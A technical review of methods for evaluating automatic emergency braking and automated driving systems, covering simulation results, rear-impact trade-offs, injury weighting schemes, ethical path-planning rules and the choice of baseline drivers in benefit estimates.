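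Hiratsuka and colleagues entered a learned program that plans the next 2.5 seconds of driving from front-camera images. It lost most of its points to collisions with slower or stationary vehicles ahead, so they added a rule-based AEB system that slows the car along its planned path and never steers. The AEB estimates the gap to the nearest obstacle, then subtracts 2.5 metres for clearance and the distance the car closes in 0.4 seconds. It brakes if stopping within the remaining distance would take a deceleration of more than 3 m/s².

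The study ran each of 150 scenes twice without AEB, twice with an AEB that searches for obstacles 10 times a second, and once with one that searches 5 times a second.

| | No AEB (300 runs) | AEB, 10 per second (300 runs) | AEB, 5 per second (150 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front collisions | 77 (25.7%) | 28 (9.3%) | 12 (8.0%) |
| Median speed of the car in those collisions | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) | 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) |
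| At-fault collisions (front or side) | 68 (22.7%) | 22 (7.3%) | 13 (8.7%) |
| Struck from behind | 30 (10.0%) | 48 (16.0%) | 28 (18.7%) |
| Left the road | 45 (15.0%) | 58 (19.3%) | 27 (18.0%) |
| Over 4 m from the recorded path | 20 (6.7%) | 24 (8.0%) | 10 (6.7%) |

(At-fault collisions include side impacts, so they should outnumber front collisions. In two of the three columns they don't, so the two counts must follow different rules.)

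AEB cut front collisions by almost two-thirds. The two AEB settings had similar collision rates, but the median speed was almost four times as high in one as in the other, and the square of the median speed was 14 times as high.

I would not conclude from this that the slower detector is safer.

The median of 2.4 m/s comes from only 12 collisions, so a few different outcomes could change it substantially. Hiratsuka and colleagues individually list ten front collisions from the first 150 runs of the faster setting. The median for those ten is about 6.8 m/s, compared with 9.1 m/s for all 28. There is also no obvious reason why searching for obstacles less often should make collisions gentler.

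These speeds are also the car's own, not closing speeds. The fastest collision on the list happened at 32.0 m/s (115 km/h), but the nearest vehicle was moving at 26.8 m/s (96 km/h) in the same direction. If that was the vehicle the car hit, the closing speed was 19 km/h. In another collision, the car was travelling at 78 km/h and the nearest vehicle was almost stationary.

The rise in road departures is probably not a direct effect of braking. In the first set of runs with AEB, the car left the road in 27 scenes. In 19 of these, it also left the road without AEB. With AEB, it braked hard in the last three seconds in only 3 of the 27. Scoring stops at the first failure, so a car that avoids a collision keeps driving and has more time to fail in another way. Two scenes that ended in an at-fault collision without AEB ended off the road with it, and two more ended too far from the recorded path.

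Being struck from behind was more common. Of the 35 scenes with an at-fault collision in the first runs without AEB, 9 still had one with AEB and 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. At-fault collisions fell by 68%, but the combined total of at-fault collisions and rear impacts fell by 29%, from 98 to 70 in 300 runs.

A rear impact stops the car's progress but does not set the challenge score to zero, so the score rewards cautious braking even when it causes a collision behind. The average score rose from 0.517 to 0.599 with AEB (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.023 to 0.143). The gain may be smaller on other scenes, because Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the AEB on the same 150 scenes they used to test it. The number of rear impacts may also be unrealistic. Other vehicles hit the car from behind in 10% of runs even without AEB, which suggests that the simulated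 traffic responds poorly to a car slowing down.

### The cost of needless braking

A driver following another car needs enough room to react. If both cars travel at speed v and the driver behind takes r seconds to start braking, the required gap is

gap = v × r + stopping distance of the car behind − stopping distance of the car in front

If two cars travelling at the same speed brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel, so the driver behind needs a gap equal to the distance covered during the reaction time. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, that gap is 13.9 metres.

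Gentler braking helps. When the system designed by Losada and colleagues predicts that a pedestrian will get clear, it brakes at 0.64 g instead of 0.83 g. This lengthens the front car's stopping distance at 50 km/h by 3.5 metres and reduces the required gap to 10.4 metres. (They print the 3.5 metres as the gap itself, but it is the saving.)

The duration of a false activation also matters, and a count of false activations does not reflect it. Suppose the second car is only 10 metres behind, and both cars can brake at 9 m/s². If a false activation of AEB brings the front car to a complete stop, the second car hits it at about 30 km/h. If AEB instead brakes for half a second and then releases, the front car slows by 16 km/h and the gap never falls below 5.5 metres.

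A rear impact can also push a stopped car into the pedestrian it braked for. If the cars weigh the same and do not rebound, they would move forward together at about 15 km/h after the 30 km/h impact. With both cars' brakes fully on, they would slide about a metre. A pedestrian standing closer than that would be hit, but a test log that ended when the front car stopped would show an avoided collision.

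Evaluators can find needless braking only if they include scenarios that do not call for it, because a car that braked for everything would do very well in a test made up entirely of emergencies. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds three harmless scenarios to a set based on Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests. In two of them, a pedestrian crosses but passes 0.9 metres to one side of the car. In the third, an obstacle blocks the view of the roadside but nobody steps out.

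The settings that reduce false activations can also make AEB miss real obstacles. An early version of the AEB in the AlpaSim entry braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 incident-free runs, mostly for cars parked at the kerb. Hiratsuka and colleagues narrowed the zone in which it reacts and made other changes. The final version braked at least a second before impact in only 29 of the 41 collisions and intervened in 19 of 62 incident-free runs. In the first set of runs with AEB, 12 at-fault collisions remained, and 6 of them involved obstacles that entered the narrower zone too late or not at all.

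### Scoring false activations by speed lost

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, score needless braking by its severity. They work for the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and tested AEB systems in 6,000 simulated scenarios that were safe but looked dangerous. For each activation, they calculate

share of speed lost = (speed at activation − lowest speed afterwards) ÷ speed at activation

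The comfort score is 100 minus the average percentage of speed lost, with a scenario counted as zero loss if AEB does not activate. Braking from 50 to 45 km/h therefore deducts 10 points in that scenario, and a full stop deducts 100. A similar safety score covers 2,000 accident scenarios. An avoided collision scores 100 points, and a collision that still happens scores the percentage of speed that AEB removed before impact.

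The learned system triggers braking based on the recent movements of the car and the road users around it. People labelled about a million short stretches of driving as needing braking or not, and a second "teacher" model labelled 100 million more. Because the teacher can label safe driving as dangerous, Wang and colleagues rejected its confident danger labels whenever the TTC was above 10 seconds. They also discarded labels near the moment of braking if an initial model could not reproduce them.

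| | Safety score | Comfort score | Average speed lost in safe scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li Auto's rule-based AEB | 47.5 | 96.2 | 3.8% |
| Learned from human labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 | 7.3% |
| Standard teacher method | 62.4 | 81.7 | 18.3% |
| Final system | 67.8 | 97.7 | 2.3% |

The standard teacher method looks much safer than the rule-based system, but it lost almost five times as much speed in scenarios where no braking was necessary. The final system did better than the rule-based system on both measures.

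Speed lost is a better measure than a count of activations, but it still does not measure harm directly. Because it is a percentage, slowing from 120 to 60 km/h receives the same penalty as slowing from 20 to 10 km/h, although the first creates a far more dangerous difference in speed with the traffic behind. The score is also the same whether or not a vehicle is following. An evaluator could add a following car to each scenario and calculate the delta-v of any rear impact.

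Li Auto then installed a version trained on a billion unlabelled stretches of driving in hundreds of thousands of cars. For the first 10 million kilometres, the software recorded when it would have braked, without braking, and the company's experts judged more than 100 activations correct for every false one. This ratio does not measure how hard the car would have braked, and this phase could not show whether the braking would cause rear impacts. After the brakes were connected, the fleet covered over a billion kilometres in six months, and the distance driven per accident was 35% higher than with the rule-based system, which equals 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The accident count comes from user reports and impact sensors, and the published result does not show rear impacts separately.

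### Rear impacts on real roads

The best direct evidence comes from *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), which compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for the same car models with and without these systems. Cars with both a collision warning and AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind 20% more often.

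If an average car strikes and is struck equally often, equipping it with AEB would reduce 100 striking crashes to 50 and increase 100 struck crashes to 120. The total would fall by 15%, much less than the 50% fall in striking crashes alone. These figures assume that the other cars don't have AEB. If the cars behind also had it and struck 50% less often, the 120 would fall to 60.

The rise did not appear with every system. Other vehicles struck cars that had only a warning system 13% less often, and cars whose AEB worked only at low speeds 12% less often. The crash counts cannot show how many of the extra rear impacts followed needless braking, since a driver can also run into a car that has braked for a real hazard.

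Many field studies could not detect a rise in how often equipped vehicles are struck from behind. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports that warnings with automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 39%, but the analysis left out crashes in which the equipped car was only struck from behind. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, used such crashes as the comparison group in one of its two analyses. That method assumes that AEB does not change how often other vehicles strike the truck from behind. If AEB halved the crashes in which the truck strikes the vehicle ahead but raised rear impacts by 20%, the ratio of the first to the second would fall to 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or 0.42, of its original value. The system would then seem to prevent 58% of the crashes in which the truck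 strikes the vehicle ahead, instead of 50%.

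## Adding up harm across people and injury levels

A single emergency can endanger a pedestrian, the people in the braking car and the people in the car behind. To compare two systems by the total harm they leave, an evaluator multiplies each person's probability of each injury level by a weight, then adds the results over all people and scenarios:

expected harm = sum of (probability of an injury level × weight of that level)

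The probabilities come from injury curves. The weights represent how many moderate injuries are as bad as one death, which crash data cannot determine.

### Four measures and their weights

The simplest measure is the expected number of deaths. It gives each death a weight of 1 and every nonfatal injury a weight of 0, so a system that prevents a hundred broken legs gets no credit. The expected number of MAIS 3+ injuries gives every serious injury and every death a weight of 1, so someone who recovers from a broken thigh counts as much as someone who dies.

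Casualty cost weights each injury level by an amount of money. The *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, adds two amounts for each injured person. One covers economic losses such as medical care and lost work. The other covers lost quality of life and is a fraction of the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, sets the value for 2025 at $14.2 million.

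| Weight of one injured person | MAIS 1 | MAIS 2 | MAIS 3 | MAIS 4 | MAIS 5 | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected MAIS 3+ injuries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Casualty cost (quality of life only) | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.266 | 0.593 | 1 |

Under the US weights, one death counts as much as about 10 MAIS 3 injuries or 21 MAIS 2 injuries. British officials use coarser categories but get a similar ratio. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* lists costs of £2,411,659 for a death, £271,003 for a serious injury and £20,892 for a slight one, so one death counts as much as about 9 serious injuries.

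The fourth measure, risk of permanent medical impairment (RPMI), does not fit in the table because it depends on which part of the body is injured. AIS grades the threat to life, but an injury that is not life-threatening can still disable someone permanently. Swedish researchers therefore followed injured car occupants for years. *Risk of Permanent Medical Impairment (Rpmi) in Car Crashes* covers 61,440 injuries, of which 5,144 (8%) caused permanent impairment, and gives the risk for each body region and AIS level.

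Swedish insurers grade impairments from 1% to 99%. Rizzi, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *The safety effect of increased pedestrian protection, autonomous emergency braking*, give the examples of 19% for an amputation through the shin and 60% for total loss of hearing. Evaluators usually report the risk of an impairment of at least 1%, or of at least 10%, which is enough to affect daily life. For a person with several injuries, the risks combine as

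RPMI = 1 − (1 − risk from injury 1) × (1 − risk from injury 2) × …

Two injuries with risks of 20% and 10% give a combined risk of 28%. Under the 10% threshold, the amputation and the deafness count equally. However, Stigson and Bostrom found in *Health status and quality of life among road users* that people with a higher degree of impairment had lost more of their health.

RPMI also leaves out death unless the evaluator adds it, as *Rating System for Serious Consequences (RSC) Due to Traffic Accidents* (1985) did. Rizzi and colleagues excluded deaths from their study of Swedish roads with limits up to 50 km/h. They found that the mean risk of a 10% impairment was 44% lower among pedestrians hit by cars with AEB than among those hit by similar cars without it. This average covers only people who were injured and survived, so it doesn't capture any benefit from collisions avoided or deaths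 prevented.

### When two measures disagree

Suppose that in 1,000 simulated emergencies, system C hits 80 pedestrians at 30 km/h and system D hits 10 at 60 km/h. The averaged German pedestrian curves give the expected injuries, and the US weights convert those injuries into a cost.

| | System C | System D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Expected MAIS 3+ injuries, including deaths | 9.0 | 5.3 |
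| Expected MAIS 2 injuries | 30.5 | 3.2 |
| Weighted total, in equivalent deaths | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Quality-of-life cost | $46 million | $28 million |

C is better by expected deaths, and D is better by expected MAIS 3+ injuries and by cost. The cost measure is a weighted total. For C, it is 30.5 × 0.047 for moderate injuries, plus 8.0 × 0.105 for people who survive a serious injury, plus 0.98 for deaths. Moderate injuries make up almost half of this total, and the other two measures exclude them.

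This calculation counts every non-fatal serious injury as MAIS 3, because the curves do not separate the higher levels. D's faster collisions probably cause more injuries at MAIS 4 and 5. But if C's injuries stay at MAIS 3, the ranking would reverse only if D's had an average weight above 0.43, and the weight for MAIS 4 is 0.266. D also ranks better under the British weights, whether the moderate injuries count as slight (1.9 equivalent deaths for D and 2.1 for C) or serious (2.2 for D and 5.3 for C). A higher value of a statistical life would raise both quality-of-life costs by the same proportion, so it would not change the ranking.

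### Probabilities that must not be added

Adding probabilities across people gives an expected number of casualties, but only if every probability refers to the same injury level. Suppose a car can either brake and hit a pedestrian at 50 km/h, or swerve into another car so that both drivers have a delta-v of 40 km/h. An evaluator with a death curve for pedestrians and a MAIS 3+ curve for occupants would compare 0.066 expected deaths with 2 × 0.050 = 0.10 expected MAIS 3+ casualties, and conclude that hitting the pedestrian does less harm.

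When the risk curves all predict the same injury level, swerving is much better than braking, whether that level is death or MAIS 3+ injury. Expected deaths are 0.066 for braking and 0.012 for swerving, and expected MAIS 3+ injuries are 0.35 for braking and 0.10 for swerving. The reward in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* gives pedestrian and occupant risk equal weight, and it avoids the error of combining different injury levels because both of its formulas predict death.

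Adding the same person's risks at different injury levels is also wrong. At 60 km/h, a pedestrian's risks of a MAIS 2+ injury, a MAIS 3+ injury and death add up to 153%, because someone who dies is counted three times. The evaluator has to subtract the risk at each level from the risk at the level below before applying weights, as in the example of C and D.

### One cost for the brakes and the bonnet

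AEB lowers the collision speed, and a softer car front lowers the injury at a given speed. Lübbe (2015), in *Integrated Pedestrian Safety Assessment*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, combines the two in a single casualty cost. The calculation has five steps:

1. Track tests show how much speed AEB removes in typical pedestrian scenarios. Applying these reductions to crash records gives a new distribution of collision speeds.
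2. A laboratory fires dummy heads and legs at the car's front at 40 km/h, and formulas extend the results to other speeds.
3. Injury curves turn the results into probabilities, weighted by how likely the head is to land at each point.
4. Each injury receives a cost that depends on the body region and severity.
5. The costs are added up, after scaling to allow for untested body regions and injuries from the ground.

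The third step takes into account that braking changes where the head lands:

distance from the ground to the head impact, measured along the car's front (mm) = 335 × ln(v) + 1.8 × height − 2,227

Here v is the collision speed in km/h and height is the pedestrian's height in millimetres. Slowing from 40 to 25 km/h moves the landing point about 16 cm towards the front of the car.

Lübbe applied the method to cars whose fronts had good, average or poor crash-test results. The table gives casualty costs as a percentage of the cost for an average front with no extra equipment, which was €667 million in the German version. The airbag is hypothetical and covers the windscreen pillars, the stiffest part a head is likely to hit.

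| | Good front | Average front | Poor front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra system | 99% | 100% | 141% |
| AEB | 84% | 84% | 119% |
| Pillar airbag | 56% | 58% | 99% |
| AEB and pillar airbag | 49% | 50% | 84% |

AEB cuts the cost by about 16% whether the car's front is poor, average or good. The cost is still higher for a car with a poor front and AEB than for one with an average front and no AEB. Going from a poor front to an average one saves 29%, and going from average to good saves 1%, so the table does not support the claim in the thesis's abstract that AEB is equivalent to a one-step improvement in the front.

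AEB and the airbag also prevent some of the same injuries, so adding their separate savings would overstate the benefit of fitting both. On a car with an average front, AEB saves 16 percentage points by itself but only 8 if the car already has the airbag.

The comparison between AEB and the airbag is less certain. Lübbe assumed that the airbag would deploy in every collision between 21 and 51 km/h, and that AEB would have no effect in the 20% of crashes that matched no test scenario. The injury costs come from American car occupants, although German hospital stays suggested that pedestrians with similar injuries cost about the same. The method also gives no margin of error.

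Lübbe used cost rather than a single injury level because a single level captures improvement only within a narrow range. On the head-injury curves in the thesis, the risk of an AIS 2+ injury rises from 10% to 90% between HIC values of about 600 and 1,100. Reducing HIC from 4,000 to 2,000 would hardly affect that risk but would prevent many critical injuries.

### Moving risk from one person to another

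The total risk across a group can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose braking in a straight line leaves a pedestrian with a 20% risk of death and the car's two occupants with none. Swerving towards a wall lowers the pedestrian's risk to 2% but gives each occupant a risk of 5%. The sum of the three risks falls from 20% to 12%.

The case for minimising total harm is that fewer people die. In 1,000 such emergencies, braking would kill 200 pedestrians, while swerving would kill 20 pedestrians and 100 occupants. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes occupants, so a policy with fewer deaths also lowers the average person's risk.

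One reply is that the average doesn't apply to everyone. Swerving removes 18 percentage points of risk from a pedestrian and adds 5 to an occupant, so anyone who is in the car more than 3.6 times as often as they are in front of it would be safer if cars braked. A second reply is that the 100 occupants would all have lived if the car had braked, and anyone who judges by the sum accepts their deaths as a fair exchange for saving others. Defenders of the sum can answer that 180 more pedestrians die if cars brake.

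Others would put the people outside the car first. The occupants chose to travel in a heavy machine that endangers others, and they have seat belts and airbags. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent, and a pedestrian usually has the better claim on all three. A related view gives priority to the worst-off, meaning whoever faces the highest risk. In the original example, both views favour swerving, as the sum does. They come apart if the swerve is more dangerous:

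| | Pedestrian | Each occupant | Sum | Highest individual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake straight | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Original swerve | 2% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| More dangerous swerve | 2% | 12% | 26% | 12% |
| Very dangerous swerve | 2% | 25% | 52% | 25% |

Minimising the sum permits only the original swerve. Giving priority to the worst-off also permits the more dangerous swerve, even though it leads to more expected deaths. A rule that counted only people outside the car would permit all three swerves, including the very dangerous one, which kills an occupant in about half of all cases. Supporters of this rule could avoid that by counting the occupants' risk as well, but giving the pedestrian's risk double weight. Braking would then score 40%, the more dangerous swerve 28% and the very dangerous one 54%.

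There is also a practical objection to sacrificing occupants. If people refuse to buy a car that might steer them into a wall, or turn the system off, the system protects nobody. The argument from consent no longer applies if the two people at risk are in an oncoming car, since they did not choose to ride in the car that swerves.

All these rules depend on the risk estimates. The swerve has the lower sum only if each occupant's risk is below 9%. Using Wang's curve instead of Joksch's rule for the occupants could change the decision.

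### Planners that weigh harm between road users

AEB that only brakes does not face this choice, but software that plans a car's whole path does. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates every road user's risk on each. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the probability that the collision would cause a MAIS 3+ injury. The planner can add these risks because they all refer to the same injury level, but it counts a survivable injury at that level the same as a death. It deliberately ignores age and sex.

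The planner first rules out paths above a maximum acceptable risk, if a safer one exists. It then scores the rest on comfort, progress and four ethical principles:

- The average risk over all road users should be low. In the original thought experiment, this is 6.7% for braking and 4% for swerving.
- Risks should be equal. The average difference between two people is 13.3% for braking and 2% for swerving.
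- The greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely the collision.
- The risk of people who caused the danger counts for less.

The last principle can reverse the decision. If the pedestrian ran out illegally and the planner halves the weight of the pedestrian's risk, the sum is 10% for braking and 11% for swerving. Any discount above 44% has this effect. (The published formula for the total score repeats the average-risk term where the responsibility term belongs, so the two would cancel out, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

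Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, leaving out responsibility because the other road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and the risks to the car were about the same. In the collisions that occurred, however, the total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners. The researchers attribute this to the small number of collisions and inaccuracies in the risk model. The collisions are the more independent test, because the lower risks are the planner's own estimates of the quantity it was built to reduce.

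*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners in 683 scenarios. One minimised the risk to the car, one the risk to everyone else, and one the average of the two. Compared with the first, the planner that used the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are percentages of different starting risks, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net benefit.

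The purely altruistic planner had the highest total risk. It put the car in considerable danger, yet other people were not consistently much safer than with the planner that used the average. This counts against ignoring the occupants altogether. Tolksdorf and colleagues did not test giving extra weight to people outside the car, so their result does not count against doing that. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to public agreement and suggest that it may differ between countries.

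## Comparing a system with a baseline in simulation

To estimate how much harm AEB prevents, evaluators choose a set of crashes and give each a weight that reflects how often it happens on real roads. They run each crash with the baseline driver, then restart it from the same positions and speeds with AEB switched on. An injury curve converts each collision speed into a risk, and an avoided collision gets a risk of zero. Multiplying each risk by its weight and adding up the results gives a weighted risk for each set of runs, and

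benefit = 1 − (weighted risk with the system ÷ weighted risk with the baseline)

The table applies this to three invented types of pedestrian emergency, with MAIS 3+ risks from the averaged German curve.

| Share of real emergencies | Baseline collision speed (risk) | Collision speed with AEB (risk) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30 km/h (11%) | Avoided (0%) |
| 25% | 50 km/h (35%) | 25 km/h (8%) |
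| 5% | 70 km/h (70%) | 60 km/h (53%) |

The weighted risk is 20.2% with the baseline and 4.7% with AEB, a benefit of 77%. Weighting the three types equally would give a benefit of only 48%, because the rare 70 km/h emergency, in which AEB does little, would count as much as the common one, where AEB prevents the collision.

### Choosing and weighting the crashes

*Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (2023) describes three ways to obtain the scenarios. Wimmer, Op den Camp and the other authors belong to P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 companies and research organisations that works to make such simulations comparable.

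The simplest way is to replay recorded crashes unchanged. These scenarios are realistic, but their number is limited to the crashes in the database, and the records are short, covering at most five seconds in the German GIDAS database.

An evaluator can also alter recorded crashes, for example to fill in a missing speed. One German project tried three values for each road user's driving speed, collision speed and deceleration, which gives up to 729 (3⁶) versions of a single crash. The extra versions allow for errors in the reconstruction, but they do not make the original crashes more representative.

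The third way is to build artificial scenarios from statistics on speeds, distances and behaviour. These can include uneventful driving, so they can also reveal needless braking. But most simulated crossings then end without a collision, so the evaluator needs a huge number of them to measure a difference. One study of a pedestrian protection system simulated 18 million crossings without the system and 100 million with it.

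Wimmer and colleagues recommend simulating the baseline in the same software as the system, even for a real crash. If investigators estimated a collision speed of 50 km/h but the software gives 46 km/h for the same driver without AEB, comparing the AEB run with the investigators' figure would credit AEB with a 4 km/h reduction it did not cause.

The weights correct for how the database was put together. The French data described earlier cover every fatal crash but only one in twenty injury crashes, so each injury crash has to count about 20 times.

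The choice of crashes can change the result greatly. *Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems*, a study for the US government by Yanagisawa, Azeredo and colleagues, applied track-test results for three production cars to recorded crashes in which the driver had made no attempt to avoid the pedestrian. In crashes involving adults walking across the road in daylight, one of the cars would have avoided 40% of those in a sample of police reports but only 7% of those in a database of fatal crashes.

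In those fatal crashes, the same car still reduced MAIS 3+ injuries by 79%. The researchers calculate this as

total reduction = share avoided + (1 − share avoided) × reduction in average risk per remaining crash

The system avoided 7% of crashes but reduced total harm by 79%, so the remaining crashes must have been about 77% less dangerous on average than the baseline crashes. Counting only collisions would therefore miss nearly all of the benefit.

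Counting avoided crashes can also overstate a system's benefit. For children crossing in daylight, the same car avoided 64% of the police-reported crashes but reduced MAIS 3+ injuries by only 38%. The remaining 36% of crashes accounted for 62% of the original injury risk, so their average risk was about 1.7 times that of the original crashes, probably because AEB had prevented the milder ones.

These estimates depend on the crashes that the researchers could reconstruct. About 80% of the records gave no travel speed.

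### Which driver the system is compared with

Imagine a car travelling at 60 km/h when a pedestrian standing in the road comes into view 25 metres ahead. A new AEB system starts full braking 14 metres away, at 9 m/s², and the car hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h, with a 5% risk of a MAIS 3+ injury. The calculated benefit of the system depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Full braking starts | Collision speed | MAIS 3+ risk | Benefit of the new AEB |
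| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reacts | Never | 60 km/h | 53% | 90% |
| Recorded driver, who braked late | 5 m away | 49 km/h | 34% | 85% |
| Attentive model driver, who reacts in 0.9 seconds | 10 m away | 36 km/h | 16% | 68% |
| Existing AEB | 12 m away | 28 km/h | 10% | 49% |
| Full straight-line braking from first sight | 25 m away | Avoided | 0% | None; the new AEB does worse |

The choice of baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A driver who never reacts favours the system unless its main purpose is to cover for inattention. Comparing the system with the recorded driver shows what would have changed in a particular crash. An existing AEB is the right baseline for a carmaker deciding whether to replace it. Full braking from the moment the hazard is visible shows the best any system could do without steering, if the brakes worked instantly and needless braking didn't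 matter.

A weak baseline also makes good and mediocre systems look similar. Compared with a driver who never reacts, the existing AEB has a benefit of 81% and the new one 90%. The new system roughly halves the remaining risk, but its benefit is only nine percentage points higher. The choice between two baselines made a similar difference in the heavy-vehicle simulations described earlier.

Recorded drivers are a weaker baseline than they seem because a crash database contains only drivers who crashed. Waymo had this problem when it tested its automated driving system, which does all the driving, in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the first study, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the system with the original drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused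 the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo (2022) acknowledged that impaired driving and similar factors may have contributed to the original crashes.

The follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released by Waymo in 2022), adds a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. This model driver takes over from the Waymo system when the conflict begins, at the car's current speed. It responds after a delay estimated from human driving data, then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without swerving.

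The Waymo system replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake in 39 cases. In 20 of these it avoided the collision without any urgent manoeuvre, and in 3 another vehicle hit it from behind. The other 16 provide the comparison:

| | Original drivers | Attentive model driver | Waymo system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Serious-injury risk, as a share of the original | 100% | 16% | 7% |

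The system's benefit is 93% compared with the original drivers and 1 − 7 ÷ 16, or about 56%, compared with the attentive driver. The 56% is still a large reduction, but it comes from a small number of crashes.

The attentive driver model also has limits as a baseline. It benefits from the Waymo system's careful approach to each conflict, so the comparison covers only what happens once evasive action is needed. In one case that approach put the model at a disadvantage. The Waymo system was driving at the speed limit, slightly faster than the original driver, and the model driver's collision was more dangerous than the real one. The model also has a single response time for each situation, whereas real attentive drivers' response times vary. Waymo developed both the system and the model driver. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe a wider set of Waymo tests that also measure both collisions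 and serious injuries against a reference driver.

### Combining simulation with track tests

The European PROSPECT project is an early example of the full method. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* reports simulations of 1,934 German crashes with and without the project's AEB. The system avoided 1,148 of them (59%) and slowed the car in all the others.

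In the use case where the car turned right across the path of a cyclist going the same way, AEB avoided only 53 of 143 crashes and mitigated the other 90. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, AEB avoided an even smaller proportion, 48 of 216, and mitigated the other 168.

The gap between collisions and deaths was widest for pedestrians. These estimates use the simulations alone:

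| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious injuries | Reduction in deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclists | 69% | 73% | 85% |
| Pedestrians | 36% | 43% | 76% |

Serious injuries fall less than deaths, partly because some people who would have died survive with serious injuries instead.

The researchers then added the results of 44 track tests with prototype cars. They treated the simulations as a first estimate of the chance of avoiding a crash and counted each track test as two simulated ones:

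chance of avoidance = (simulated crashes avoided + 2 × tests avoided) ÷ (simulated crashes + 2 × tests)

(The researchers use the median of a probability distribution, which is very close to this fraction.) For a car turning left at 15 km/h towards a cyclist coming from the left, the first estimate was based on 20 crashes that were avoided and 11 that weren't. One successful test changed the totals to 22 and 11, which raised the estimated chance of avoidance from about 65% to 67%.

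To estimate injuries, the researchers predicted a collision speed for each crash in case AEB failed to avoid it. The expected harm from the crash is then

(1 − chance of avoidance) × injury risk at the predicted collision speed

They fitted a curve to the results at the tested speeds to estimate the chance of avoidance at all other speeds. In the right-turn case, the curve wrongly gives a faster car a higher chance of avoiding the cyclist. They acknowledge that the car's initial speed is a poor predictor of avoidance in that case.

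The track tests had little influence on the final result. When the researchers ignored them, the estimated reductions from AEB were 78% for deaths and 58% for serious injuries. When they counted each test ten times, the reductions were 79% and 63%. The prototypes avoided a collision in every test, so the tests could only raise the estimated chance of avoidance and provided no information about collision speeds. Tests without collisions may be common, since test dummies are expensive and project teams have good reason to run only the tests they expect to pass.

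Finally, the researchers scaled the German results up to the European Union. Each cyclist aged 55 or under who died in the German data stands for 522 in the EU, and each older cyclist who died outside a town stands for 948. If every car had the system and it always worked, braking alone would save about 1,840 cyclists and pedestrians a year. The estimate falls to between 264 and 317 if 20% of cars have the system and it is switched on in 82% of those.

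### Scenarios avoided and harm avoided

Leo, Fredriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females*, built artificial scenarios instead of replaying crashes. They took the distributions of speeds from 531 reconstructed crashes and the frequencies of different conflicts from European statistics. The weight of each scenario is a product of probabilities:

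weight = P(injury severity) × P(type of conflict) × P(car speed) × P(pedestrian speed) × P(road condition)

If 70% of crashes cause slight injuries, 40% of those involve a pedestrian crossing from the left, and 75% of those happen on a dry road, the combination accounts for 21% of crashes. Leo and colleagues divided car speeds into five equally likely steps and pedestrian speeds into ten, so each pair of speeds would account for one-fiftieth of that, or 0.42% of crashes. They treated the two speeds as independent within each type of crash because there were too few crashes to measure how the speeds vary together.

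In the baseline, neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts. The simulated AEB brakes when the time to collision falls to one second. It avoided the crash in 24,081 of 61,914 scenarios (39%) but reduced the weighted crash risk by 81.7%.

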